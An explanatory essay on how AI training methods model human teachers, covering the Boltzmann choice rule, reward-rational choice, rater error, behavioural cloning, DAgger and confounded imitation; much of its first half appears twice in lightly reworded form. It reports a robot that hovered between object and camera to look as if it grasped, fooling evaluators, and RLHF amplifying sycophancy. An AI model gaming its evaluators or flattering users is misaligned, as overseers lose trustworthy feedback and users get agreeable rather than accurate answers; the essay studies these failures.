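# How AI training methods model the people they learn from

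## What a learning algorithm assumes about the person who teaches it

Many AI systems learn what to do from people. Developers collect demonstrations, comparisons between two outputs, ratings, corrections or written rules, and a training algorithm uses them to shape the system's behaviour. To infer what a person wants from what they did, the algorithm needs an assumption about how wants lead to actions, which researchers call a human model. It is usually simple (people mostly pick what they like better), and papers often give it one equation and little discussion.

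An early experiment shows how the assumption can fail. The AI laboratories OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots by showing a person two short video clips at a time and asking which came closer to the intended task. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that one robot, which was supposed to grasp an object, instead held its manipulator between the object and the camera so that it "only appeared to be grasping it". The evaluators rewarded what looked like success, and training reinforced the behavior. The team fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

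Even careful evaluators could have made this mistake. They wanted the hand to grasp the ball, saw what looked like a grasp, and answered accordingly. Their answers were good evidence of what they wanted, but the algorithm treated those answers as feedback on what the hand had actually done. Lang and Forré (2025) point out in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* that if the developers know the evaluator believed the hand had grasped the ball, they can attribute the positive feedback to grasping, but the rating itself does not record that belief.

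### Policies, trajectories, rewards and returns

Stating the problem exactly takes a few terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to achieve a high score. A policy is the rule by which the system chooses its actions. In symbols, π(a | s) is the probability that it takes action a in situation s. A trajectory is the sequence of situations and actions that results, ξ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …). A reward r(s, a) scores a single step, and the return adds up the rewards along the trajectory:

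G(ξ) = r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller γ makes later steps count for less. For the robot hand, a situation is the position of the fingers and the ball, an action is a movement of the joints, and a trajectory is one whole attempt. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apply the same terms to chatbots, treating the prompt as the situation and the entire response as the action. Many methods then treat each prompt separately, so there is only one step and the return equals the reward.

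In textbook reinforcement learning a programmer supplies r. For many tasks nobody knows how to write it down; Christiano, Leike and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, the paper behind the OpenAI experiments, give the example of scrambling an egg. The algorithm therefore has to estimate r from feedback, and this is where the human model comes in. In its general form it is a conditional probability,

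P(f | w, b, o),

the probability that a person gives feedback f if they want w, believe b and saw o. Given such a model, Bayes' rule runs it backwards. A candidate w becomes more credible to the extent that it would have made the observed feedback likely. Most training methods leave b and o out, and calculate as though the person had seen everything relevant in the trajectory and understood it.

### What is inside the person

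"Internal state" loosely means whatever in a person shapes their feedback. Four parts of it matter for training, and each can change what a given rating means.

A person's beliefs are what they take to be true, or the probabilities they give to the possibilities. Suppose three evaluators all prefer a clip with the hand in front of the ball to one with the hand far off to the side. The first thinks the hand has grasped the ball. The second sees that it hasn't, but counts getting near as progress. The third also sees the gap, but has misread the instructions and thinks the task is to hold the hand up in front of the ball. All three give the same label, but it supports a reward for grasping in the first case, for approaching in the second and for hovering in the third. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) formalizes beliefs as probabilities over what may have happened, given what the person observed.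 A later section discusses this approach.

A goal is the outcome the person wants, not the output they approve of when judging. The first and third evaluators differ in both belief and goal, which is why their labels are so hard to tell apart. In the 2017 experiments, the contractors' goals came partly from Christiano and colleagues, who gave them a one- or two-sentence description of each task.

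Planning ability is how well someone works out which actions lead to the goal. It matters for people who judge behavior as well as for those who demonstrate a task. The clips in the 2017 experiments lasted one to two seconds, so evaluators often had to guess whether a half-finished movement would lead to the goal. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) represents this ability as a planner, a function that takes in a reward and returns a policy. A perfectly rational person's planner returns the best policy for that reward, while a short-sighted person's planner may return a different one.

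The last part is the person's passing condition, such as attention, fatigue and mood. Contractors in the 2017 work compared several hundred to several thousand pairs per task and spent an average of three to five seconds on each pair. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists fatigue and interface design among the causes of variation in human judgements, and recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits to catch drifting labels. Reinforcement learning was poorly suited to such drift from the start. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that its methods are built for a reward that is a fixed function of situation and action, whereas a person's judgements may shift over many labels in a row while the algorithm treats every label as independent.

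### The Boltzmann choice rule

The standard human model ignores most of this and keeps one number for everything that might make a person choose the worse option. Under the Boltzmann choice rule people choose better options more often, with odds that grow exponentially in the difference in value. For two options A and B with values V_A and V_B, the rule gives

P(A over B) = exp(β V_A) / [exp(β V_A) + exp(β V_B)] = 1 / [1 + exp(−β (V_A − V_B))].

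This two-option case is the Bradley–Terry model. The rationality parameter β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. If A is worth 1 more than B, a person with β = 1 picks A 73% of the time, and a person with β = 2 picks it 88% of the time. At β = 0 the choice is a coin toss, and as β grows, the probability of picking the better option approaches 100%. Only the difference in value enters the formula, so adding 10 to both values changes nothing. Doubling every value while halving β also changes nothing, so a difference of 1 has no meaning until someone fixes β.

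Psychologists and economists used the Boltzmann rule long before AI researchers did. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) offer a justification for it in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*. They consider a person who settles for good enough, and whose choices fall short of the best option by some fixed amount on average. Of all the choice patterns that fit this description, the Boltzmann rule makes the fewest additional assumptions (it has maximum entropy). A larger shortfall corresponds to a smaller β.

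Christiano and colleagues made small psychological hypotheses about the evaluator while training a robot to do backflips. They used the rule with the value of a clip set to the sum of its estimated rewards, and added a 10% chance that the evaluator answers at random, which caps the predicted probability of choosing the better clip at 95%, however large the gap in value. They also left out discounting, and noted that this could be read as assuming that the person does not care when in the clip something good happens.

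The robot hand example shows what happens when the rule leaves out the evaluator's beliefs. Suppose a grasp is worth 1, anything else is worth 0, and β = 2. In clip A the hand is between the ball and the camera, and in clip B it is visibly empty and off to the side. An evaluator who mistakes clip A for a grasp will choose it 88% of the time, while one who can see the gap between the hand and the ball will choose it 50% of the time. If an algorithm receives the 88% and assumes the evaluator saw what happened, it must infer that A's return exceeds B's by 1. Since clip A contains no grasp, the algorithm credits the hand's position between the ball and the camera. If the human model includes the evaluator's mistaken belief, the algorithm infers from the same 88% that grasping is worth 1.

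### Feedback as a choice from a set of options

The Boltzmann rule needs a set of options, which in a comparison are the ones shown on the screen. Other kinds of feedback don't look like choices, but Jeon and colleagues propose treating them as choices too, an approach they call reward-rational choice. For each kind of feedback, a designer specifies the options the person could have chosen and a "grounding" that maps each option to robot behaviour, since only behaviour has a return. The probability of choosing option c from the set C is then proportional to exp(β G(ψ(c))), where ψ is the grounding.

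| Feedback | Options the person is assumed to have | What an option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two trajectories on the screen | The trajectory itself |
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have shown | The trajectory itself |
| Correction (a push on a robot's arm) | Every push the person could have given | The robot's path, bent smoothly through the corrected point |
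| Switching the robot off | Switch it off, or leave it alone | Standing still from that moment on, or carrying on as planned |
| Praise or punishment | Praise, or punish | What the robot did, or what the person expected it to do |

How much a person's choice reveals depends on the options they had. A demonstration provides more information than a comparison because the person passed over every other trajectory they could have shown, rather than just one. The approach also explains some common sense about language. A robot told not to go into the water could obey by never moving, but the formula takes into account that a person who wanted it to stay put would have said so.

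Robotics researchers still use the scheme. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses it to compare how quickly different kinds of feedback narrow down the reward. With five pieces of feedback of each kind, demonstrations ruled out the most candidate rewards. With unlimited feedback, comparisons did best because they can rank trajectories that no sensible demonstrator would produce. These results assume a person who never errs, since the analysis treats each choice as a strict constraint on the reward. It would be unwise to apply them to tired contractors without further tests.

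Praise fits the table least neatly. Experiments have found that people reward and punish a robot relative to what they expected of it, and Jeon and colleagues build this into the grounding. An evaluator who has just watched fifty hopeless attempts may praise a near miss that another evaluator would mark down, so the model has to include the evaluator's expectation, which is a kind of belief, before it can interpret the feedback. The designer also has to guess the option sets when they are implicit, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can lead to a wrong reward. They add that a robot with a misspecified human model may do worse than one whose designer wrote the reward by hand.

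### Noise and systematic error

How much damage a wrong human model does depends largely on the kind of error the person makes. Random error, such as a finger slipping on the button, favors neither clip. It moves the better clip's share of the votes towards one half but leaves it ahead, so a large enough data set will still show which clip is better. Systematic error pushes the votes in the same direction each time. If the camera angle hides the gap between hand and ball from everyone, a thousand more labels from that angle will reinforce the algorithm's wrong answer.

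Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, put this into a short formula. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the family of methods to which the 2017 experiments belong.) Let p₀ be the probability that raters prefer one response under normal conditions. If a fraction f of the labels comes from raters in some altered condition, such as prolonged stress, and that condition shifts the probability by δ, the data will show

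p₀ + f·δ.

With f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, an even split becomes 53 to 47. A thousand independent labels would leave a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the shift would be hard to notice. A million would measure the 53% very precisely but would not remove the extra 3 points. Raters who share a workplace tend to make correlated errors, which reduces precision further. In one illustrative calculation, 1,000 raters in groups of 200 with a correlation of 0.1 give about as much precision as 48 independent raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present stress among raters as a hypothesis, and nobody has yet measured f or δ in real training data. The arithmetic still applies to any persistent shift, such as one caused by a bad camera angle.

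There is better evidence that real ratings contain systematic errors. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for cases in which the same person had rated the same or nearly the same material more than once. One annotator gave an identical exchange of greetings scores of 10, 50 and 100 out of 100, which looks like random error. In a data set of harm ratings, however, the less consistent annotators also rated content as less harmful, by about 13 points on average, and removing them changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. Some of this gap may come from the scale, since a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to contradict themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues also acknowledge that it is an open question whether filtering out such annotators would produce a better reward model.

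Giving each labeller their own β can account for people who are unreliable, but not for people who are reliably wrong, because no positive β makes the worse option the likelier choice. If most evaluators prefer a convincing fake grasp to a clumsy real one, the algorithm can fit their answers only by changing the reward. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, make a related criticism of the rule as a model of action. People's mistakes are correlated over time, so the two propose predicting whole policies, which lets a person's earlier deviations inform the prediction of later ones.

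Researchers disagree somewhat about how much harm a wrong model of the person does. Chan and colleagues simulated people with known biases and let an algorithm infer their rewards. In one grid world, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because the larger one lies beyond their planning horizon. The algorithm, assuming Boltzmann noise, infers that the nearby reward cannot be much smaller than the distant one. Across their small random environments, treating biased people as noisy sometimes gave worse results than ignoring the data and keeping the algorithm's initial guess. Yet when the algorithm was given the correct bias, it often learned more than it could from a perfectly rational person. In a driving simulation, a driver who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same under all four candidate rewards and so revealed almost nothing about which one applied, whereas a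 driver who planned only three steps ahead behaved differently under different rewards. Even a model with the right type of bias but the wrong strength frequently did better than assuming noise.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked whether a small error in the human model causes only a small error in the inferred reward. In the worst case, for tasks with continuous actions, one can construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose true reward is far from the inferred one. This construction is contrived because it alters behaviour at precisely the actions in the data set. The expected squared error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the human model under a smoothness condition, roughly that raising the value of an option never makes a person less likely to choose it.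 Many simulated biases met this condition, but a simple navigation problem can break it.

I think these results are compatible, because a short-sighted planner differs greatly from a noisy one, and an error bound proportional to that difference allows a large error.

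## What a learning algorithm assumes about the person who teaches it

Many AI systems learn what to do from people's demonstrations of a task, comparisons between two outputs, ratings, corrections or written rules. To infer what a person wants from what they did, the training algorithm needs an assumption about how wants lead to actions. Researchers call this assumption a human model. It is usually simple (people mostly pick what they like better), and papers often state it in one equation with little discussion.

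An early experiment by the AI laboratories OpenAI and DeepMind shows how the assumption can fail. The laboratories trained simulated robots by showing a person two short video clips at a time and asking which came closer to the intended task. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that one robot, which was supposed to grasp an object, instead held its manipulator between the object and the camera, so that it "only appeared to be grasping it". The evaluators rewarded the apparent success, and training reinforced the behavior. The team fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

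Even careful evaluators could have given these answers. They wanted the hand to grasp the ball, saw what looked like a grasp, and answered accordingly. Their answers were good evidence of what they wanted, but the algorithm treated them as feedback on what the hand had actually done. Lang and Forré (2025) point out in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* that if developers know the evaluator believed the hand had grasped the ball, they can assign the positive feedback to grasping. However, the rating itself doesn't record that belief.

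### Policies, trajectories, rewards and returns

Stating the problem exactly takes a few terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to achieve a high score. A policy is the rule by which the system chooses its actions. In symbols, π(a | s) is the probability that it takes action a in situation s. A trajectory is the sequence of situations and actions that results, ξ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …). A reward r(s, a) scores a single step, and the return adds up the rewards along the trajectory:

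G(ξ) = r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller γ makes later steps count for less. For the robot hand, a situation is the position of the fingers and the ball, an action is a movement of the joints, and a trajectory is one whole attempt. For chatbots, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) treats the prompt as the situation and the entire response as the action. Many methods then treat each prompt separately, so there is only one step and the return equals the reward.

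In textbook reinforcement learning a programmer supplies r. For many tasks nobody knows how to write it down; Christiano, Leike and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, the paper behind the OpenAI experiments, give the example of scrambling an egg. The algorithm therefore has to estimate r from feedback, and this is where the human model comes in. In its general form it is a conditional probability,

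P(f | w, b, o),

the probability that a person gives feedback f if they want w, believe b and saw o. Given such a model, Bayes' rule runs it backwards: a candidate w becomes more credible to the extent that it would have made the observed feedback likely. Most training methods leave b and o out, and calculate as though the person had seen everything relevant in the trajectory and understood it.

### What is inside the person

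"Internal state" is a loose term for whatever in a person shapes their feedback, including beliefs, goals, planning ability and temporary conditions such as tiredness. A difference in any of these can change what a rating means.

A belief is what a person takes to be true, or the probabilities they assign to different possibilities. Suppose three evaluators all prefer the clip with the hand in front of the ball to a clip with the hand far off to the side. The first thinks the hand has closed on the ball. The second sees that it has not, but counts getting near as progress. The third also sees the gap, but has misread the instructions and thinks the task is to hold the hand up in front of the ball. All three give the same label, but the first evaluator's label should count towards a reward for grasping, the second's for approaching and the third's for hovering. *When Your AIs Deceive You*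 (2024) treats beliefs formally, as probabilities over what may have happened given what the person observed, which a later section discusses.

A person's goal is the outcome they want, as distinct from the output they approve when judging. It is hard to tell beliefs from goals using labels alone, because someone who mistakes hovering for grasping gives the same labels as someone who wants hovering. In the 2017 experiments, the contractors' goals also came partly from Christiano and colleagues, who gave them a one- or two-sentence description of each task.

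Planning ability is how well someone works out which actions lead to the goal. It matters for people who judge a task as well as those who demonstrate it. The clips in the 2017 experiments lasted one to two seconds, so an evaluator often had to guess whether a half-finished movement would lead to the goal. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, represent this ability as a planner, a function that takes in a reward and returns a policy. A perfectly rational person's planner returns the best policy for that reward, while a short-sighted person's may return a different one.

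Temporary conditions such as attention, fatigue and mood can affect a person's judgements. Contractors in the 2017 work compared several hundred to several thousand pairs per task, spending an average of three to five seconds on each. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, says that human judgements vary with fatigue and interface design, among other things, and suggests calibration tasks and periodic audits to catch labels that drift over time. Reinforcement learning handles such drift badly. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that its methods assume a reward is a fixed function of situation and action, whereas a person's judgements may shift over many labels in a row while the algorithm treats every label as independent.

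### The Boltzmann choice rule

The standard human model ignores most of this and keeps one number for everything that might make a person choose the worse option. Under the Boltzmann choice rule people choose better options more often, with odds that grow exponentially in the difference in value. For two options A and B with values V_A and V_B, the rule gives

P(A over B) = exp(β V_A) / [exp(β V_A) + exp(β V_B)] = 1 / [1 + exp(−β (V_A − V_B))].

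This two-option case is the Bradley–Terry model. The rationality parameter β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. If A is worth 1 more than B, a person with β = 1 picks A 73% of the time, and a person with β = 2 picks it 88% of the time. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows the chance of picking the worse option approaches zero. Only the difference in value enters the formula, so adding 10 to both values doesn't change the probabilities. Doubling every value while halving β also leaves them the same, so a difference of 1 has no meaning until someone fixes β.

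The Boltzmann rule is also common in psychology and economics. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) offers a justification for it, based on a person who settles for good enough and whose choices fall short of the best option by some fixed amount on average. Of all the choice patterns that fit this description, the Boltzmann rule requires the fewest further assumptions (it has maximum entropy). A larger shortfall corresponds to a smaller β.

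Christiano and colleagues' paper about teaching robots to do backflips contains a few small psychological hypotheses about the evaluator. They took the value of a clip to be the sum of its estimated rewards, and they assumed a 10% chance that the evaluator answers at random, which caps the predicted probability of the better clip at 95%, however large the gap in value. They also left out discounting, which they noted could be read as assuming that the evaluator does not care when in the clip something good happens.

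The robot hand example shows what happens when the rule leaves out the evaluator's beliefs. Suppose a grasp is worth 1 and anything else 0, with β = 2. In clip A the hand is in front of the ball, and in clip B it is visibly empty and off to the side. An evaluator who mistakes clip A for a grasp will choose it 88% of the time, while one who can see the gap between hand and ball will choose it 50% of the time. An algorithm that assumes the evaluator saw what really happened will infer from the 88% that A's return exceeds B's by 1. Clip A contains no grasp, so the algorithm will assign that value to what the clip does contain, a hand held between the ball and the camera. If the algorithm's model of the evaluator includes the mistaken belief, it will infer from the same 88% that grasping is worth 1.

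### Feedback as a choice from a set of options

The Boltzmann rule needs a set of options. In a comparison, the person sees those options on the screen, but other kinds of feedback do not look like choices. Jeon and colleagues propose treating them as choices anyway, an approach they call reward-rational choice. For each kind of feedback, a designer specifies the options the person could have chosen and a "grounding" ψ that translates each option into robot behaviour, since only behaviour has a return. The probability of choosing option c is then proportional to exp(β G(ψ(c))).

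| Feedback | Options open to the person | What an option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two trajectories on the screen | The trajectory itself |
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have shown | The trajectory itself |
| Correction (a push on a robot's arm) | Every push the person could have given | The robot's path, bent smoothly through the corrected point |
| Switching the robot off | Switch it off, or leave it alone | Standing still from that moment on, or carrying on as planned |
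| Praise or punishment | Praise, or punish | What the robot did, or what the person expected it to do |

How much an algorithm can infer from a person's choice depends on what else they could have chosen. A demonstration carries more information than a comparison because the person passed over every other trajectory they could have shown, rather than just one. The approach also accounts for some common sense about language. A robot told not to go into the water could comply by never moving, but a person who wanted it to stay put would have said so. The formula captures this by counting "stay put" among the instructions the person could have given.

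Robotics researchers still use the scheme. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) applied it to compare how quickly different kinds of feedback narrow down the reward. Demonstrations left the smallest range of candidate rewards when there were five pieces of feedback of each kind, but comparisons did best with unlimited feedback because they can rank trajectories from across the whole range of possible behaviour. These results hold for a person who never errs, since the analysis turns each choice into a strict constraint on the reward. Applying them to tired contractors without further tests would be unwise.

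Praise fits the scheme least well. Experiments have found that people reward and punish a robot relative to what they expected of it, and Jeon and colleagues build this into the grounding. An evaluator who has just watched fifty hopeless attempts may praise a near miss that another evaluator would mark down. So the model has to include the evaluator's expectation, which is a kind of belief, before anyone can interpret the feedback. When the options a person chooses from are implicit, the designer has to guess them, and a wrong guess can lead to a wrong reward. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with a misspecified human model may end up with a worse reward than a designer could have written by hand.

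### Noise and systematic error

How much damage a wrong model of the human does depends largely on the kind of error the person makes. Random errors, such as a finger slipping on the button, have no preferred direction. They move the better clip's share of the votes towards one half but leave it ahead, so the algorithm will recover the correct order from a large enough data set. Systematic errors lean the same way each time. If the camera angle hides the gap between hand and ball from everyone, a thousand more labels from that angle will increase the algorithm's confidence in the wrong answer.

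Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, put this into a short formula. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the family of methods to which the 2017 experiments belong.) Let p₀ be the probability that raters prefer one response under normal conditions. If a fraction f of the labels comes from raters in some altered condition, such as prolonged stress, and that condition shifts the probability by δ, the data will show

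p₀ + f·δ.

With f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, an even split becomes 53 to 47. A thousand independent labels would leave a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, enough to make the shift hard to notice. A million would measure the 53% very precisely but would not remove the extra 3 points. Raters who share working conditions also make correlated errors. In one illustrative calculation, 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, are worth about 48 independent ones. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present stress among raters as a hypothesis, and they have no measurements of f or δ from real training data. But the arithmetic applies to any persistent shift, including one caused by a bad camera angle.

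There is firmer evidence that real ratings contain systematic errors. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for cases in which the same person had rated the same or nearly the same material more than once. One annotator gave an identical exchange of greetings scores of 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. In a data set of harm ratings, the less consistent annotators also rated content as less harmful, by about 13 points on average, so their inconsistency may not be pure noise. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. Some of the 13-point gap may come from the scale itself, since a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to contradict themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues also acknowledge that it is an open question whether filtering out such annotators would produce a better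 reward model.

Giving each labeller their own β can account for people who are unreliable, but not for people who are reliably wrong, because no positive β makes the worse option the more likely choice. If most evaluators prefer a convincing fake grasp to a clumsy real one, the algorithm can fit their answers only by assigning the fake a higher reward. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) makes a related criticism of the Boltzmann rule as a model of action. Because people deviate from the best course in consistent ways, the paper proposes predicting whole policies, which lets a person's earlier deviations inform the prediction of later ones.

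It is less clear how much harm a wrong model of the person does. Chan and colleagues simulated people with known biases and had an algorithm infer their rewards. In one grid world, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because a larger one lies beyond their planning horizon. An algorithm that assumes Boltzmann noise infers that the small reward cannot be much worse than the large one. Treating biased people as noisy gave worse results than ignoring the data and keeping the initial guess. But when the algorithm modeled the bias correctly, it often learned more from a biased person than it could from a perfectly rational one. In a driving simulation, a driver who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same under all four candidate rewards and so revealed almost nothing about which one applied, while a driver who planned three steps ahead behaved differently under different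 rewards. A model with the right type of bias but the wrong strength still frequently did better than one that assumed noise.

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) studied whether a small error in the human model can cause a large error in the inferred reward. In the worst case it can. For tasks with continuous actions, one can construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose true reward is far from the inferred one. This construction is contrived because it alters behaviour at precisely the actions in the data set. Under a smoothness condition, roughly that raising the value of an option never makes a person less likely to choose it, the expected squared error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the human model. Many simulated biases met this condition, although a simple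 navigation problem can violate it.

The two sets of results are compatible, because a short-sighted planner differs greatly from a noisy one, and a proportional bound allows a large error when the difference is large. The bound also covers only the reward, and Hong and colleagues could not give one for the behaviour of a system trained on that reward, because some environments magnify small differences between the true and learned rewards. The robot hand suggests how this can happen. The hand would rarely land by chance in exactly the position that fools the camera, but training pushes the policy towards whatever scores well, and so towards cases where the human model is wrong.

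### Labellers and users

The formulas refer to a single person, but in practice the labeller, who compares or rates outputs for training, is often not the user of the trained system. Most of the contractors' robotics tasks in 2017 involved environments they did not know. According to *Users as Annotators* (2025), the major language-model companies employ teams of full-time annotators. The paper explores collecting comparisons from users instead. Users are plentiful and can express their own preferences directly, but they have no incentive or obligation to answer consistently, so the method has to estimate the quality of their labels and filter out the poor ones.

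A labeller who judges on someone else's behalf also has to judge what that person would like. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) examines one result, a systematic bias towards answers that agree with the opinion in the user's prompt. A labeller who doesn't share the opinion may still favour such an answer because it seems more supportive. When labellers wrote the prompt themselves, their liking for being agreed with could add to the bias, and the paper conjectures that training on their labels produces more sycophantic systems than training on labels from independent people.

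Designers also give up some control over what a system pursues when it learns from users. Jeon and colleagues think this may be desirable for a home robot, but not for an autonomous car, where designers might need to impose some constraints before any user gives feedback.

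## People as demonstrators in imitation learning and inverse reinforcement learning

In a demonstration, a person performs a task while the system records it. Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce the recorded behaviour, whatever the reasons for it. Inverse reinforcement learning searches for a reward that would explain the behaviour, then trains a policy to earn that reward. Suppose a driver takes a detour every morning because of roadworks. A policy trained to imitate the driver may keep taking the detour after the roadworks have gone. An algorithm that infers that the driver wants to get to work quickly can return to the shorter road, but its inference has to account for the driver having known about the roadworks.

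### Behavioural cloning

The standard method of imitation learning is behavioural cloning. It treats the recordings as a list of situations s and actions a, and picks the policy that makes the recorded actions most probable. In symbols, it maximizes

Σ log π(a | s),

summed over all recorded pairs. If demonstrators turned left in 70 of 100 recordings of the same junction, the winning policy turns left 70% of the time. No reward appears in the formula, and the demonstrator need not be any good at the task. The human model is correspondingly thin. Cloning replaces P(f | w, b, o) with P(a | s), on the assumption that the recorded situation settles the odds of each action, so that the person's wants and beliefs need no separate mention.

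Developers of language models use the same method under the name of supervised fine-tuning. They collect written demonstrations, such as a labeller's answers to a set of prompts, and train the model to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) from the text before it. The situation is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the training loss is

−Σ log π(tokenⱼ | prompt, token₁, …, tokenⱼ₋₁).

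Minimizing this loss is the same as maximizing the cloning objective, so *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) lists the two in a single row of its comparison of training methods.

### Errors that compound

A cloned policy learns only from situations the demonstrator encountered. Its first mistake may lead to a situation the demonstrator never encountered, where further mistakes are more likely. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) states that a policy that errs with probability ε per step in the expert's situations can make up to T²ε mistakes on average over a task of T steps. This is because the policy has a chance ε of erring at each of the T steps, and one error can lead to mistakes on up to T others. If ε = 0.1% and T = 100, the bound is 10 mistakes, compared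 with an average of 0.1 if the predictions were independent.

Their remedy, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), is to ask the expert about situations the learner gets into. Training starts with ordinary demonstrations. The learner then attempts the task, and the expert labels every situation it reaches with the action they would have taken. The developers add these labels to the data, retrain the policy on all the data so far, and repeat. In early rounds the expert can also take the controls for a fraction of the steps, so that the new data doesn't come entirely from situations a better learner would never reach. The expected extra loss falls from T²ε to roughly uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the loss if the expert takes over straight afterwards. u is small when a mistake is easy to correct, such as a small swerve, but it can be as large as T when one mistake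 ruins everything that follows, and the advantage then disappears.

Li and colleagues applied DAgger to small language models that repair software, with a larger model rather than a person as the teacher. They tested the students on 466 real software issues from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. A student with 4 billion parameters resolved 22.9% of them after supervised fine-tuning, which is plain cloning, and 27.3% after DAgger. A student with 8 billion parameters resolved 23.4% and 29.8%, respectively. In the smaller student's own attempts, its choices first moved closer to the teacher's as fine-tuning went on and then drifted away, while under DAgger they stayed close.

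DAgger assumes that the expert can immediately give the right action for any situation. *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (2025) objects that this fits language-model agents poorly, because many actions turn out right or wrong only much later, and because DAgger relies fully on a teacher that makes mistakes. The objection concerns AI teachers, but it seems at least as strong for a person who has to judge step 40 of an attempt they would never have made.

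Compounding error may also be less inevitable than the T² bound suggests. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) show that the shortfall from cloning with the logarithmic objective above grows only in proportion to T if the expert always does the same thing in the same situation and the learner uses the same policy at every step. Under those conditions, querying the expert cannot improve on cloning without further assumptions. In their tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the gap between learner and expert did not widen on longer tasks. Quadratic growth can still occur when the expert's behaviour varies.

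However, the analysis assumes that the expert's policy is one the learner could adopt. This assumption fails when the expert acts on information the learner cannot see.

### What the demonstrator knew

Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference*, give the example of people who demonstrate driving for a self-driving car. The drivers have heard the weather forecast and slow down when there may be ice, even if the ice is invisible, but the car has no forecast. If it uses only the current situation, it can do no better than choose at random between the drivers' icy-day and dry-day speeds. If it uses the whole trip so far, it can try to infer whether there is ice, but it may treat its own high speed as evidence that the road is dry.

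The forecast is a confounder, a hidden cause of both what the person does and what happens next. Confounders matter for inverse reinforcement learning as well as for cloning. According to *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the performance guarantees for both depend on the expert and the imitator observing the same things.

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls the car's mistake self-delusion. In its simplest example, there are two boxes, one with a prize and the other with a frog. The expert knows which box has the prize and always opens that one. A model trained on recordings of the expert correctly learns that whichever box the expert opens contains the prize. When the model has to choose for itself, it has no information about where the prize is, so it picks a box at random. It then predicts with certainty that this box contains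 the prize, because the opened box did in every recording.

Their second example has five slot machines. One machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which is best, plays it 60% of the time and plays each of the others 10% of the time. The imitator has learned all these probabilities from recordings, but nobody tells it which machine is best today. It gives each machine a 20% chance, happens to play machine 3, and loses.

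If the imitator treats its own play as an expert's, playing machine 3 multiplies the odds that machine 3 is best, relative to each other machine, by 0.6/0.1 = 6. This is because experts play the best machine six times as often as any given other. The loss multiplies those odds by 0.25/0.75 = 1/3. Together the two factors double the odds, so the imitator becomes more confident in machine 3 after playing it and losing. Only the factor of 1/3 is legitimate, because the imitator chose the machine without knowing anything about it.

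| Losses in a row on machine 3 | Belief that machine 3 is best, counting own plays as evidence | Belief that machine 3 is best, counting only payouts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 33% | 8% |
| 2 | 50% | 3% |
| 3 | 67% | 1% |

Ortega and colleagues ran each of the two kinds of imitator three times, with twenty plays per run. Of the imitators that counted their own plays, one chose machine 3 in 19 of 20 plays and won five times, although machine 1 was the best. Another settled on machine 2, and only the third found machine 1. All three imitators that counted only payouts were playing mostly machine 1 by the end. Six runs are weak evidence on their own, but the results match the arithmetic. More recordings would not help, because the model already predicts the expert perfectly. The mistake comes from feeding it the imitator's actions in place of the expert's.

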